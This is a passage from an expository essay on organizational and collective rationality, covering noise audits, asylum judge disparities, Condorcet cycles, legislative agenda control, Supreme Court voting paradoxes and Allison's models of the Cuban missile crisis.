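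Regulators can agree on a price and still make decisions that don't follow it. The EPA notes that only one federal environmental law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, explicitly calls for a formal comparison of costs and benefits, and that some laws prohibit using one. Presidents have ordered agencies to analyze major rules anyway, but the result is one consideration among several. The benzene rule for waste operations cost $19 million per life-year. Even without adjusting that figure for inflation, it is about 30 times the $611,000 that Kearsley gives as the health department's central value for a life-year in 2026.

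An agency can also stop pricing a benefit. In 2024 the EPA justified a stricter limit on fine particles by estimating that it would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032. In January 2026 the agency announced that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the costs of regulation are uncertain too, yet the EPA still reports them in dollars.

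The EPA then repealed greenhouse gas standards for power plants in September 2026. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health benefits lost through dirtier air are worth more than double the EPA's estimate of the savings. If that is right, the repeal doesn't fit the values the government applies elsewhere. The EPA's leaders might answer that they don't trust the health estimates, which would make this a dispute about beliefs. But expected-utility maximizers who are unsure how many people a pollutant kills would weigh their best estimate of the deaths against the costs instead of leaving the deaths out.

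### Underwriters who price the same risk

No two regulations are exactly alike, so critics can always point to a difference between them. A noise audit avoids this problem by giving several people in one organization the same case. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit at a large insurance company. The company's executives wrote realistic descriptions of customers, and underwriters independently set premiums for these customers without knowing that the exercise was meant to measure their disagreement.

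To measure the noise, the auditors took pairs of underwriters who had priced the same customer and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. The median difference was 55 percent, which is what they would get if one underwriter asked for $10,000 and the other for $17,600. Most executives had expected about 10 percent. Among claims adjusters, who estimate what the company will have to pay out, the median difference was 43 percent.

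Such an audit doesn't require knowing the correct premium. If two underwriters quote $10,000 and $17,600 for the same customer, at least one is wrong, whatever the company's goals are. The errors don't cancel out, because the company loses customers when it charges too much and loses money on the ones it attracts by charging too little.

An insurer might reasonably tolerate some disagreement if having a second underwriter check every quote cost more than it saved, but the executives of the audited company had no idea how much disagreement there was, so they probably weren't making that trade-off. A stronger objection is that the cases were hypothetical, and underwriters might take more care with real customers or ask colleagues about difficult cases.

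Audits can also show what kind of disagreement an organization has. In a 1981 study, 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average sentence was seven years, but two judges typically differed by almost four years on the same offender. Kahneman and colleagues divide this variation into level noise, which is differences in the judges' overall severity, and pattern noise, which arises when, for example, one judge is unusually hard on fraud and another on robbery. The two were about equally large, so about half the variance in sentences for a given offender would have remained even if all the judges had been equally severe on average.

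### Asylum judges in the same court

Most courts have never run a noise audit, but many assign cases to judges more or less at random. The judges decide different cases, but over hundreds of cases each should receive about the same mix of strong and weak claims, so large differences in their decisions must come mainly from the judges.

In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag used this idea to study American asylum decisions. Asylum lets people stay in the country if they have a well-founded fear of persecution at home. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Chance can't explain a gap this large. If two judges applied the same standard and would each grant 40 percent of claims in the long run, their rates over 100 cases would usually be between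 30 and 50 percent.

If the two Miami judges received similar cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 percent of them. The figure would be exactly 83 percent if the generous judge would have approved everyone the strict judge approved, and higher otherwise. But two judges who each grant half their cases could agree about every applicant or about none. Comparing grant rates therefore reveals level noise but not pattern noise, even when cases are randomly assigned, and so tends to understate inconsistency.

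Later data show a similar pattern. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, analyzed asylum decisions from 2008 to 2014, adjusting for characteristics such as an applicant's nationality and whether the applicant had a lawyer. It estimated that a typical applicant's chance of success varied from judge to judge by 47 percentage points for those who had come forward voluntarily and by 57 points for those claiming asylum as a defense against deportation.

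Some of this variation may still reflect real differences between cases. Assignment isn't perfectly random, since a court may give one judge most of the detained applicants, who often have weaker claims or no lawyer. Nationality is also a crude guide to the strength of a claim, because a Colombian journalist with a file of death threats looks the same in the data as a Colombian who mainly wants a better job. But such differences could explain the Miami figures only if the court had sent nearly all the strong claims to one judge and nearly all the weak ones to the other.

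The law can also differ between places and over time. Each immigration court follows the precedents of the federal appeals court for its region, so a judge in Miami and one in San Francisco may both be right to decide similar cases differently. In 2018 the attorney general made it much harder to win asylum on the basis of domestic violence, and a successor reversed the decision in 2021. Comparing judges in one court during the same years removes most of this variation, so the gap within Miami is stronger evidence than a gap between cities.

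Another explanation is political. The attorney general appoints immigration judges, so a court may contain judges whom several administrations chose for different reasons. Judges' backgrounds also seem to matter. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that female judges granted asylum in 54 percent of cases and male judges in 37 percent. Each judge may apply a sincere and stable view of the law, but the court as a whole then applies several standards, and an applicant's outcome depends on which judge happens to hear the case.

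## Voting records of courts, legislatures and electorates

Members of a legislature or a supreme court vote together, unlike asylum judges, who decide alone. Collective voting can produce majority cycles and verdicts that contradict the group's own reasons. Arrow's theorem and later results proved that such failures are possible. Researchers have searched surveys, ballots and judicial opinions to find out how often they occur.

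### Elections

A Condorcet winner is an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote. If the leading options form a cycle, there is none. Most ballots record only a first choice, so ordinary election results cannot reveal a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, instead used surveys taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated each party or candidate on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair.

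Barbaro and Kurella found a Condorcet winner in every election except Peru's 2011 presidential race, and that cycle disappeared once they adjusted for underrepresented groups of voters. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including unpopular ones, and found cycles in only 5 of 8,099. If voters had ranked the options at random, about 9 percent of the sets, or roughly 700, would have formed cycles. They note that Adrian van Deemen's 2014 review of earlier research had considered the question far from settled, largely because reliable data were scarce.

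The likely explanation is that voters' preferences are similar in structure, even when voters disagree. A large electorate includes voters with almost every possible ranking of the parties, so preferences are never strictly single-peaked. But cycles are unlikely as long as few voters rank the middle party last.

In a survey on the 2017 Dutch election, respondents preferred the centrist party D66 to the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD to the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have produced a cycle, since respondents also preferred D66 to GroenLinks. The simplest way to reverse both would be to add voters who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only 50 of the 938 respondents ranked them that way.

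Ranked-choice ballots provide more direct evidence, because voters rank the candidates themselves. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections they examined. One of the American exceptions was a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. In head-to-head comparisons, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson took the seat.

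An electorate can have coherent majority preferences and still not act on them. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, majority preferences among Andy Montroll, Bob Kiss and Kurt Wright contained no cycle. Montroll would have beaten each rival head to head, but Kiss won under the city's instant-runoff system, which eliminates the weakest candidates one at a time. Wright would have won if the city had counted only the first choices on the same ballots.

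### Small groups

Small groups seem less likely to have a Condorcet winner. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service and found a winner of this kind in about 74 percent of them. The polls with a winner had an average of 33 ballots and nine options, while the American elections had an average of about 71,000 voters and five candidates.

Ties may explain much of the difference. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) points out that an even number of voters can produce a tie between the leading options even if their preferences are single-peaked. If two options are equally popular and people vote independently, ten voters will split evenly about 25 percent of the time, but 70,000 voters only about 0.3 percent of the time. A tie need not be incoherent, since one person can also like two options equally.

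Cycles could also be more common in the polls because they offer more options. If a large group ranked options at random, it would lack a Condorcet winner about 9 percent of the time with three options and about 45 percent of the time with nine. Todd and Volić do not separate ties from cycles, so the remaining 26 percent is an upper limit on the share of polls with a cycle among their leading options.

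### Legislatures and the power of the agenda

Legislators can usually propose new options, whereas voters in an election choose from a short list. When legislators vote on policies that involve several issues at once, no policy can beat all the others unless their preferences balance one another almost perfectly. Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that without that balance, a series of majority votes can generally lead from any policy to any other, so someone who controls the order of votes could in principle obtain almost any result.

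Suppose three legislators are dividing a $100 million budget. Each wants as much as possible for their own district, and the member from District 1 controls the agenda.

| Proposal (in $ millions) | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Members who prefer it to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First change | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2 and 3 |
| Second change | 10 | 0 | 90 | 1 and 3 |
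| Third change | 98 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

After three votes, District 1 has almost everything. The third proposal could even have given District 1 $11 million, District 2 $1 million and District 3 nothing, wasting the other $88 million. Members 1 and 2 would still have voted for it, so the series of majority votes would have worked as a money pump, leaving all three districts with less than they started with.

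The plan fails if members look ahead, because members 2 and 3 would reject the first change if they foresaw the last one. Laboratory committees have also behaved less chaotically than McKelvey's theorem might suggest. In experiments that Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott published in 1978, groups tended to choose policies near the middle even when no policy could beat all the others.

The political scientist William Riker thought that cycles and manipulation had shaped American history. One of the cases in his *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) is a 1956 bill to help states build schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from Harlem, proposed denying the money to segregated schools. The House of Representatives adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker argued that the majority preferences formed a cycle: one majority preferred the amended bill to the original, another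 preferred no bill to the amended one, and a third would have preferred the original to no bill.

The House never held a vote between the original bill and no bill, so Riker had to infer the third majority. About 200 members voted for the amended bill. If all of them would also have supported the original, it would have needed about 15 more votes to pass, most likely from southern Democrats who wanted the money but not desegregation.

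The first majority is also doubtful. Nearly 100 members, almost all Republicans, voted for the amendment and then against the bill. They may have opposed any federal aid and supported the amendment only to make the bill fail.

Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that this cycle and nearly all the others rested on mistaken inferences about what members wanted. If a majority also preferred passing no bill to passing the original, the House chose the Condorcet winner. If a majority preferred the original to no bill, the amendment's tactical supporters may have defeated a bill that most members wanted. The votes alone are not enough to determine which account is right.

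In 1981, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast offered a different explanation for why visible chaos is rare. Legislatures divide subjects among committees, let them decide which bills come to a vote, and often restrict amendments. These rules can make a policy stable even if majority preferences would otherwise cycle, a result they called structure-induced equilibrium.

Suppose a budget consists of two amounts, and each of three members wants it to be as close as possible to their own favorite, measured by straight-line distance on a graph of those amounts.

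| | Favorite defense budget ($ billions) | Favorite schools budget ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Member 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Member 3 | 50 | 20 |

If the legislature votes on each budget separately, it chooses the median amount for each, $20 billion. A proposal to change either budget alone would then lose. But members 1 and 3 would both prefer $25 billion for defense and $25 billion for schools. As long as the rules prevent anyone from proposing both changes together, both budgets stay at $20 billion.

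The legislature will look consistent from year to year, but its choice depends on how it divides subjects among committees. If it gave both budgets to one committee and allowed amendments to the whole package, a majority could replace the $20 billion budgets.

Riker objected that members also choose the rules. Those who lose under one set of rules have a reason to change them, so conflict over policy may return as conflict over procedure. But rules are often harder to change than bills, so they can still delay a cycle for a long time.

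### Courts that reject what their reasons imply

Judges' written opinions make some contradictions easier to find, because they often show how each judge would answer the separate questions in a case. *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1998, concerned a law that made a former coal company pay for retired miners' health care. The company argued that the law took its property without compensation and violated its right to due process, either of which would have made the law unconstitutional.

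| Justices | Unlawful taking of property? | Due process violation? | Unconstitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor and three others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breyer and three others | No | No | No |
| Majority | No, 5–4 | No, 8–1 | Yes, 5–4 |

The company won the case despite losing on both of its arguments, because the Court votes on the outcome rather than on each issue. A vote on each issue would have upheld the law. This is a real instance of the doctrinal paradox, but it does not prove that the justices' preferences formed a cycle. Whether they did depends on how the justices ranked the positions they did not take, which can rarely be determined from their opinions.

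Such a contradiction can arise even if a case seems to raise only one question. David Cohen's *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010) identifies eleven cases in which one majority of the Supreme Court accepted a precedent as good law, another thought it applied to the case, and a third voted against the result it required. Earlier researchers had found up to twenty voting paradoxes of other kinds.

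Cohen's main example is *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation*, a 2007 case about whether taxpayers could challenge a White House program they said promoted religion. In 1968 the Court had allowed taxpayers to bring a similar challenge to spending that Congress had specifically authorized. Three justices accepted the earlier decision but thought it did not cover this program. Two thought it did cover the program but wanted to overrule it. The other four accepted it and thought it covered the program. The justices therefore voted 7 to 2 to keep the precedent and 6 to 3 that it covered the program, but 5 to 4 against the taxpayers.

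Nobody had asked the Court to overrule the earlier decision. If the two justices who wanted to overrule it had instead followed it as they understood it, the taxpayers would have won 6 to 3. Cohen argues that a justice can sometimes change the outcome of a case by raising the question of whether to overrule a precedent, even without persuading any colleague to do so. A justice who adds a question to a case can thus have some of the power of an agenda-setter in a legislature.

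Friedman and Weymark (2021), in *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, showed that Cohen's cases have the same logical structure as the doctrinal paradox. The two premises are that the precedent is good law and that it applies, and the conclusion is that the Court should follow it. They also looked for new examples among 19 decisions from 2010 to 2018 in which no majority agreed on an opinion. Only one, *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland*, might qualify. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected the relevant precedent in that case but did not say whether it would have applied, so classifying the case requires guessing his view.

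A judge who rejects one premise need not discuss the other, so some contradictions may never appear in the written record. Judges may also hide contradictions deliberately. Friedman and Weymark cite Philippe Mongin and Samuel Ferey's suggestion that a member of France's Constitutional Council drafted a 1985 decision so that it would obscure a contradiction. Researchers could examine that case because the Council releases its full minutes after 25 years.

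The Supreme Court came close to another paradox in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Five justices voted to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, so there was no contradiction. Chief Justice John Roberts wanted to uphold Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks without overruling *Roe* entirely. If one of the five had joined Roberts, five justices would have voted to keep *Roe*, probably seven would have held that it forbade the ban, and six would still have voted to uphold the ban.

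### Similar preferences or hidden conflict

The evidence that preferences are similar enough to prevent cycles is strongest for national elections. Survey respondents rated each party separately, so nobody could hide a cycle by controlling the order of votes. The same respondents might be less consistent about how to divide a budget. In the three-district example, a majority can improve on any division by taking money from one district and sharing it between the other two, so cycles are unavoidable however well the legislators get along.

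Legislative records are much weaker evidence of similar preferences, because many of the votes that could reveal a cycle never take place. A law may survive for decades because most members prefer it to every alternative, or because a committee blocks votes on the alternatives. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need members' rankings of the alternatives, including those never voted on.

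A legislature whose rankings never cycle could still violate the independence axiom when the results of its policies are uncertain. Groups voting by majority violated the axiom in Baillon and colleagues' lottery experiments.

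## Case studies and data on states in foreign policy

A president, prime minister or dictator usually has the final say on war, so majority cycles matter less than they do in a legislature. If any part of a government acts as one agent, it should be the small group around the leader during an international crisis.

### Why theorists treat states as single actors

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) assumes that states are unitary actors that want at least to survive. Waltz knew this was a simplification. He wanted to explain broad patterns, such as why states tend to balance against a powerful rival, and he didn't think the explanation required wise leaders. He argued that, like firms in a market, states that do badly will copy the successful ones or fall behind.

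In *The War Trap* (1981), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita modeled leaders as starting a war only if its expected utility is positive. He assumed that one leader dominates the decision, partly because a group might have cyclical preferences and so no utility function. He estimated each side's chance of winning from its military and economic resources, and how much it valued the other's policies from how similar their alliances were. In conflicts since 1816, the states that attacked nearly always had positive estimated expected utility. But strong states would also have attacked weak ones if their leaders had followed a simple rule such as "never attack a stronger country," so the result is limited evidence that leaders weigh values and probabilities.

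According to Zagare and Slantchev, game theory made its earliest and most significant contributions to international relations in the study of war between states. The best-known puzzle in this work comes from James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each. Country A would win a war with a probability of 0.6, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both would prefer any division that gave A between 50 and 70 to war. Fearon's main answers were that each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it, or may not trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance of power changes.

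The puzzle arises only if whoever chooses war also bears its costs. If B's president would be sure to lose office after giving up half the territory but might stay in office after losing a war, the president may fight even though war leaves B as a whole worse off. Fearon recognized this possibility but set it aside because he wanted to know whether war could occur between rational, unitary states.

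The puzzle also assumes that a country's leader knows what its officials know. Suppose A's generals correctly put the chance of victory at 0.6, but A's president believes it is 0.9. The president will demand at least 80 and B will concede no more than 70, so they will fight. To an outsider this looks like a disagreement between two countries, even though A's generals had the right estimate.

### Three models of the Cuban missile crisis

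In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. Twelve days after Kennedy first heard of the missiles, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove them. Allison explained these events with three models.

Allison's first model treats each state as one chooser. It explains the American blockade as a choice among options that ranged from ignoring the missiles to invading Cuba. The blockade was forceful enough to show resolve, took advantage of American naval strength close to home, and left Khrushchev to decide whether to start shooting. The model explains Soviet behavior less well. Soviet crews left the missile sites uncamouflaged and built some of them before antiaircraft missiles were ready to keep spy planes away. This makes little sense if Moscow wanted secrecy, but if it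 wanted the Americans to notice, it had no reason to ship the missiles in secret.

In the second model, a government is a collection of organizations that follow routines, much as Cyert and March's department store did when it set prices. Soviet crews built the missile sites as they would have at home, where they had never needed to hide them, and the air-defense forces kept to their own timetable. When asked about a limited strike on the missiles, the U.S. Air Force offered an existing plan for a much larger attack and would not promise to destroy every missile. This helped turn Kennedy toward a blockade. Within a week, specialists had concluded that a limited strike was more practical than Kennedy had been told.

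In the third model, a decision results from bargaining among officials who want different things. Kennedy leaned toward an air strike at first, and so did the military chiefs. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, Attorney General Robert Kennedy and presidential adviser Theodore Sorensen favored a blockade, and the president trusted them more than he trusted the supporters of a strike. With other advisers, he might have bombed Cuba. Allison had little evidence about the debate in Moscow, but suggested that some Soviet officials may have wanted to defend Cuba while others wanted a cheap way to catch up with American nuclear forces.

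### What the archives changed

Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, and historians published transcripts in the 1990s, when Soviet records also began to open. Some of this evidence favors the first model. Khrushchev came up with the idea of sending the missiles and pushed it through the Soviet leadership despite the doubts of a senior colleague, Anastas Mikoyan, so there is little sign of a bargain among factions.

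Khrushchev's messages during the Cuban missile crisis show that an observer can mistake one person's change of mind for a conflict within a government. On October 26 he offered to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next morning he also demanded that it remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Some of Kennedy's advisers guessed that hard-liners had overruled him. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali later concluded from Soviet records that Khrushchev had changed his own mind, because an American attack had begun to seem less likely and he thought he could get better terms. On their account, the added demand was a coherent response to new information.

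The recordings also show that Kennedy was more willing than most of his advisers to trade away the Jupiters. On the evening of October 27, his brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles would be gone within months. Kennedy kept this promise secret from most of the group advising him. American policy followed the president's wishes on the decision that did most to end the crisis.

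The evidence on routines is mixed. In 2022 Russia released military documents about the Cuban missile crisis, and the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok used them to offer an explanation for the exposed missile sites that involves bad information more than habit. Soviet planners had assumed that palm trees would hide the missiles, but the troops found that the trees grew too far apart.

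Other episodes fit Allison's second model better than he could have known. On October 27, while Khrushchev was looking for a way to end the crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day, another U-2 on a routine air-sampling mission strayed over Soviet territory. Either incident might have started a war that both leaders wanted to avoid.

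Allison and Philip Zelikow used some of the new evidence in the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book. Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition still didn't explain the crisis, and that it left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

The unauthorized shooting is enough to disprove the claim that states always act as one. A single crisis can also show in detail how a failure of control happens, but not how common such failures are, especially since historians study the most dramatic crises most closely. Leaders watch their subordinates more carefully in a crisis than at other times, so a failure of control in October 1962 suggests that such failures are more common in ordinary years. For the same reason, Kennedy's success in getting his way on the Jupiters is weak evidence of how much control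 presidents have over routine policy.

### The president's power and the logic of the models

*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) argues that the bureaucratic account underrates the president, who appoints department heads, decides which of them to listen to and can dismiss them. If department heads bargain within limits the president has set, the results may mostly reflect the president's values. Krasner also thought the account excuses elected leaders too easily, because voters can't hold a president responsible for decisions attributed to the bureaucracy.

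The Jupiter missiles in Turkey became a test of this argument. According to Allison, Kennedy had ordered their removal months before the crisis, and officials had failed to carry out the order. Krasner's view suggests that Kennedy hadn't cared enough to insist. Later research supports Krasner, since historians have found no clear order, only a request in August 1962 to study how to remove them.

A president can insist on only a few things at a time. Kennedy could track individual ships during the blockade of Cuba because he had put almost everything else aside. Even a leader who can overrule any department will leave most decisions to the departments, and those decisions may not fit together.

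Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the logic of all three models and concluded that each needed substantial reformulation. They thought the first model was a weak version of rational choice because it took too little account of how each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Their objections to the second were that simple routines can produce complicated behavior and that routines also make organizations more capable. For example, a navy that had never practiced stopping ships could not have blockaded Cuba at a few days' notice.

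Bendor and Hammond objected mainly that Allison's third model combines too many factors. It includes rank, personality, departmental interests, bargaining skill and misunderstanding, so almost any outcome fits it. They also objected that it mostly leaves out hierarchy, although Kennedy's advisers worked for him. They suggested classifying theories by how many people decide, whether their goals conflict, how rational they are and how much they know. This separates causes that the third model combines. Officials who want different things may behave like the three directors whose votes formed a cycle, while officials who share a goal but know different things are closer to Marschak's teams.

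Allison's bargaining model also keeps much of the assumption it was meant to replace. *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, an E-International Relations essay, points out that the model treats senior officials much as Waltz treats states, as self-interested actors competing with one another. A critic could question whether the Defense Department acts as a single actor, just as Allison questioned whether the United States does, since the department also consists of rival services with different routines.

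### Are most great-power decisions rational?

In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that states are rational most of the time. They reject expected-utility maximization as a definition of rationality because leaders seldom know the relevant probabilities. They instead call a state's decision rational, whether or not the policy succeeds, if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and emerges from genuine deliberation among the main policymakers. A credible theory has realistic assumptions, a consistent logic and some supporting evidence.

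They examine 14 decisions by great powers and count ten as rational. These include Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, both of which ended in ruin for the attacker. The four they count as nonrational include the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They argue that the Bush administration suppressed debate and relied on discredited ideas, such as the belief that outsiders could impose democracy by force and that it would then spread through the region.

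Judging a decision separately from its result is sensible, because a good gamble can fail. But reviewers have objected that the definition is too easy to meet. Scholars have proposed many theories that count as credible, and some of them recommend opposite policies, so a leader can find one to support almost any policy. Critics also dispute which theories should count, and complain that the definition leaves out much of what psychologists have learned about how leaders misread evidence.

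Finding that ten out of 14 decisions were rational doesn't show that most foreign policy decisions are. Mearsheimer and Rosato deliberately chose cases that other scholars had called irrational, so the cases are useful for challenging those scholars but aren't a representative sample. Even if the 14 had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 42 and 92 percent.

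Mearsheimer and Rosato count a policy as rational if it rests on a credible theory and officials debated it properly. This standard is also much weaker than coherence. A government could meet it while threatening a rival in Europe on the theory that threats make rivals back down and, in the same month, making concessions to a similar rival in Asia on the theory that threats provoke rivals. Unless the government can point to a relevant difference between the two rivals, it has no single set of beliefs.

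### What advisers tell presidents

Allison popularized the saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit, which implies that diplomats will urge diplomacy and defense officials will urge force. The political scientist Robert Schub tested this in 2022 with records of 61 occasions, from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration, when American presidents considered using force. The records contain 5,404 statements by 176 people, made in memos to the president or in meetings the president attended.

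To compare what the departments wanted, Schub read the records and judged whether senior civilians at the State Department or the Defense Department had taken the more aggressive position. In nearly half the crises, their positions did not really differ. Defense was more aggressive in 30 percent and State in 25 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In 1969, Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia, while Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved it. In 1972, Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, while Rogers consented.

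The departments differed more in what they talked about. Schub sorted 475 passages by hand, by whether they concerned an adversary's military strength or its politics, such as a government's popularity or its will to fight. He then trained a program to classify the rest, and it was right about 88 percent of the time in tests. State Department officials talked more about politics. They also used words expressing uncertainty roughly 12 percent more often than other officials. Schub attributes this partly to the subject, since an adversary's politics are harder to observe than its tanks, and partly to the diplomats' skill at recognizing what they didn't know. He also found some sign that State Department officials were more tentative whatever the subject.

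Before American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defense officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the country. But a State Department official warned that nobody knew which side the Dominican troops outside the capital would take. A president who heard only the defense officials would have had a clearer but less accurate picture.

Schub's results support Krasner's view of officials' goals over Allison's, at least when officials are in front of the president during a crisis. They don't rule out parochial behavior in budget disputes, where a department has more to gain and the president is less likely to be watching. Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025) note in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* that researchers have studied some groups of officials much less than others.

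*Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) examined every American case in a standard database of international crises. It found that leaders' traits and the way they organized their advisers helped explain how much violence the United States used, even after allowing for differences in power and the setting of the conflict. This is compatible with a state that acts as a single agent during each presidency, but the state may be time-inconsistent if the next president has different values.

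### Institutions that keep leaders uninformed

If departments hold different information, a leader's decisions will depend on which information reaches them. Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) studies this using data on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Jost classifies countries by the rules that connect leaders with their diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers. In integrated institutions, these officials advise the leader regularly and can check one another's claims. In siloed ones, they report to the leader but not to each other. In fragmented ones, the leader largely decides without them. Jost's *Decision by Design* (2018) describes an early version of the data, which covered 857 official bodies and 5,339 officials.

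States failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the international crises they started, according to Mastro's (2025) book review, *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start crises in which they failed. Mastro also reports that the kind of institution a state had predicted its performance better than whether it was a democracy.

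A high failure rate doesn't by itself show bad judgment. If success is worth 3 and failure is worth −1, a crisis with a 40 percent chance of success has an expected value of 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A leader who always took such chances would fail most of the time and still be maximizing expected utility. The difference in failure rates between kinds of institution is better evidence about judgment, provided that the states in each group faced similar opportunities.

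Some of the failures that Jost attributes to poor information could come from leaders' political insecurity. Leaders choose their institutions, and nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed theirs enough to move from one type to another. Jost argues that leaders exclude officials whom they see as political threats, because a well-informed official can embarrass or even overthrow them. But an insecure leader may also have other reasons to start a risky crisis, such as rallying public support.

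Comparing the same leader at different times removes some of these differences. In 1962, when Mao Zedong still consulted widely, China handled a crisis over Taiwan without serious misjudgments. By 1969 he had cut himself off from the bureaucracy during the Cultural Revolution. He approved an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, expecting it to make Moscow ease its pressure on China, but Moscow escalated. Some Chinese diplomats had privately doubted that the Soviet threat was as severe as he thought. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost, 2023) finds that such institutions help explain most of China's miscalculations between 1949 and 2012. But much else had changed by 1969, including Mao's age and the severity of the dispute with Moscow.

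In Pakistan, officials could not check one another. In 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved the army's plan to seize heights near Kargil, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries would not tolerate the operation, but Sharif had no reliable way to weigh their judgment against the army's, so the state acted without using information its own officials had.

Mastro objects that Jost's cases make the missing information look clearer than it was. Officials are often uncertain, and departments may read the same evidence differently. Leaders can also receive good advice and reject it because it conflicts with what they already believe. Kertzer and colleagues similarly found in experiments that groups were as prone to hawkish biases as individuals. Better institutions may give a leader more of what the government knows without improving the leader's reasoning.

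Messages can also go wrong on their way out of a government. In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) used sources from six countries to study India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965. They argue that poorly designed institutions add noise to a leader's messages to an adversary. In Fearon's puzzle, B might then reject an offer that A's leader never meant to make, or miss one that both leaders would have accepted.

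### Why rivalry between states is a weak filter

States seldom die, as Waltz himself observed when comparing them with firms. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 66 deaths among 207 states between 1816 and 2000, and conquest has eliminated very few since 1945. By comparison, about half of new American businesses close within five years. Leaders can therefore often keep themselves uninformed without war or competition quickly eliminating their states.

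A state can die without having chosen badly. Fazal found that countries lying between two rivals were especially vulnerable, however they were governed. A large country with weak neighbors can make serious mistakes for decades and survive. President Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam despite war games that predicted failure. The United States lost the war but remained the most powerful country in the world. A company that misjudged its market as badly might have gone bankrupt or attracted a takeover bid, but nobody can buy a badly run state and replace its management.

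Leaders are much easier to remove than states, and many lose office after losing a war. But a leader who might fall to a coup next year has good reason to worry more about the generals than about a foreign crisis that may never come. The pressure to stay in power can therefore lead leaders to prefer siloed and fragmented institutions, which make a country more likely to miscalculate.

Rivalry can still spread good practices by imitation. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, other powers copied its general staff, a permanent group of officers who planned for war in peacetime. Prussia's victories were quick and its methods were visible. Diplomacy is harder to learn from a rival because crises are rare, luck affects how they end, and records of how the rival reached its decisions may stay secret for 30 years or more.

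## Trials and cases of what makes organizations pursue one goal

Prussia's general staff was one of many devices for making a large organization act together. Others coordinate modern airliner programs, in which thousands of suppliers make parts that have to fit. These sometimes fail, as in 2006, when Airbus had to delay deliveries of its A380 because wiring made in Hamburg didn't fit the aircraft in Toulouse. This happened partly because German and French engineers were using different versions of the same design software. But the first airline received its A380 the following year, so the program got most things to fit.

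Some measures meant to make an organization pursue one goal make its choices more consistent, while others only increase its output. The best way to learn what a measure does is to see what happens when someone introduces it.

### Pay

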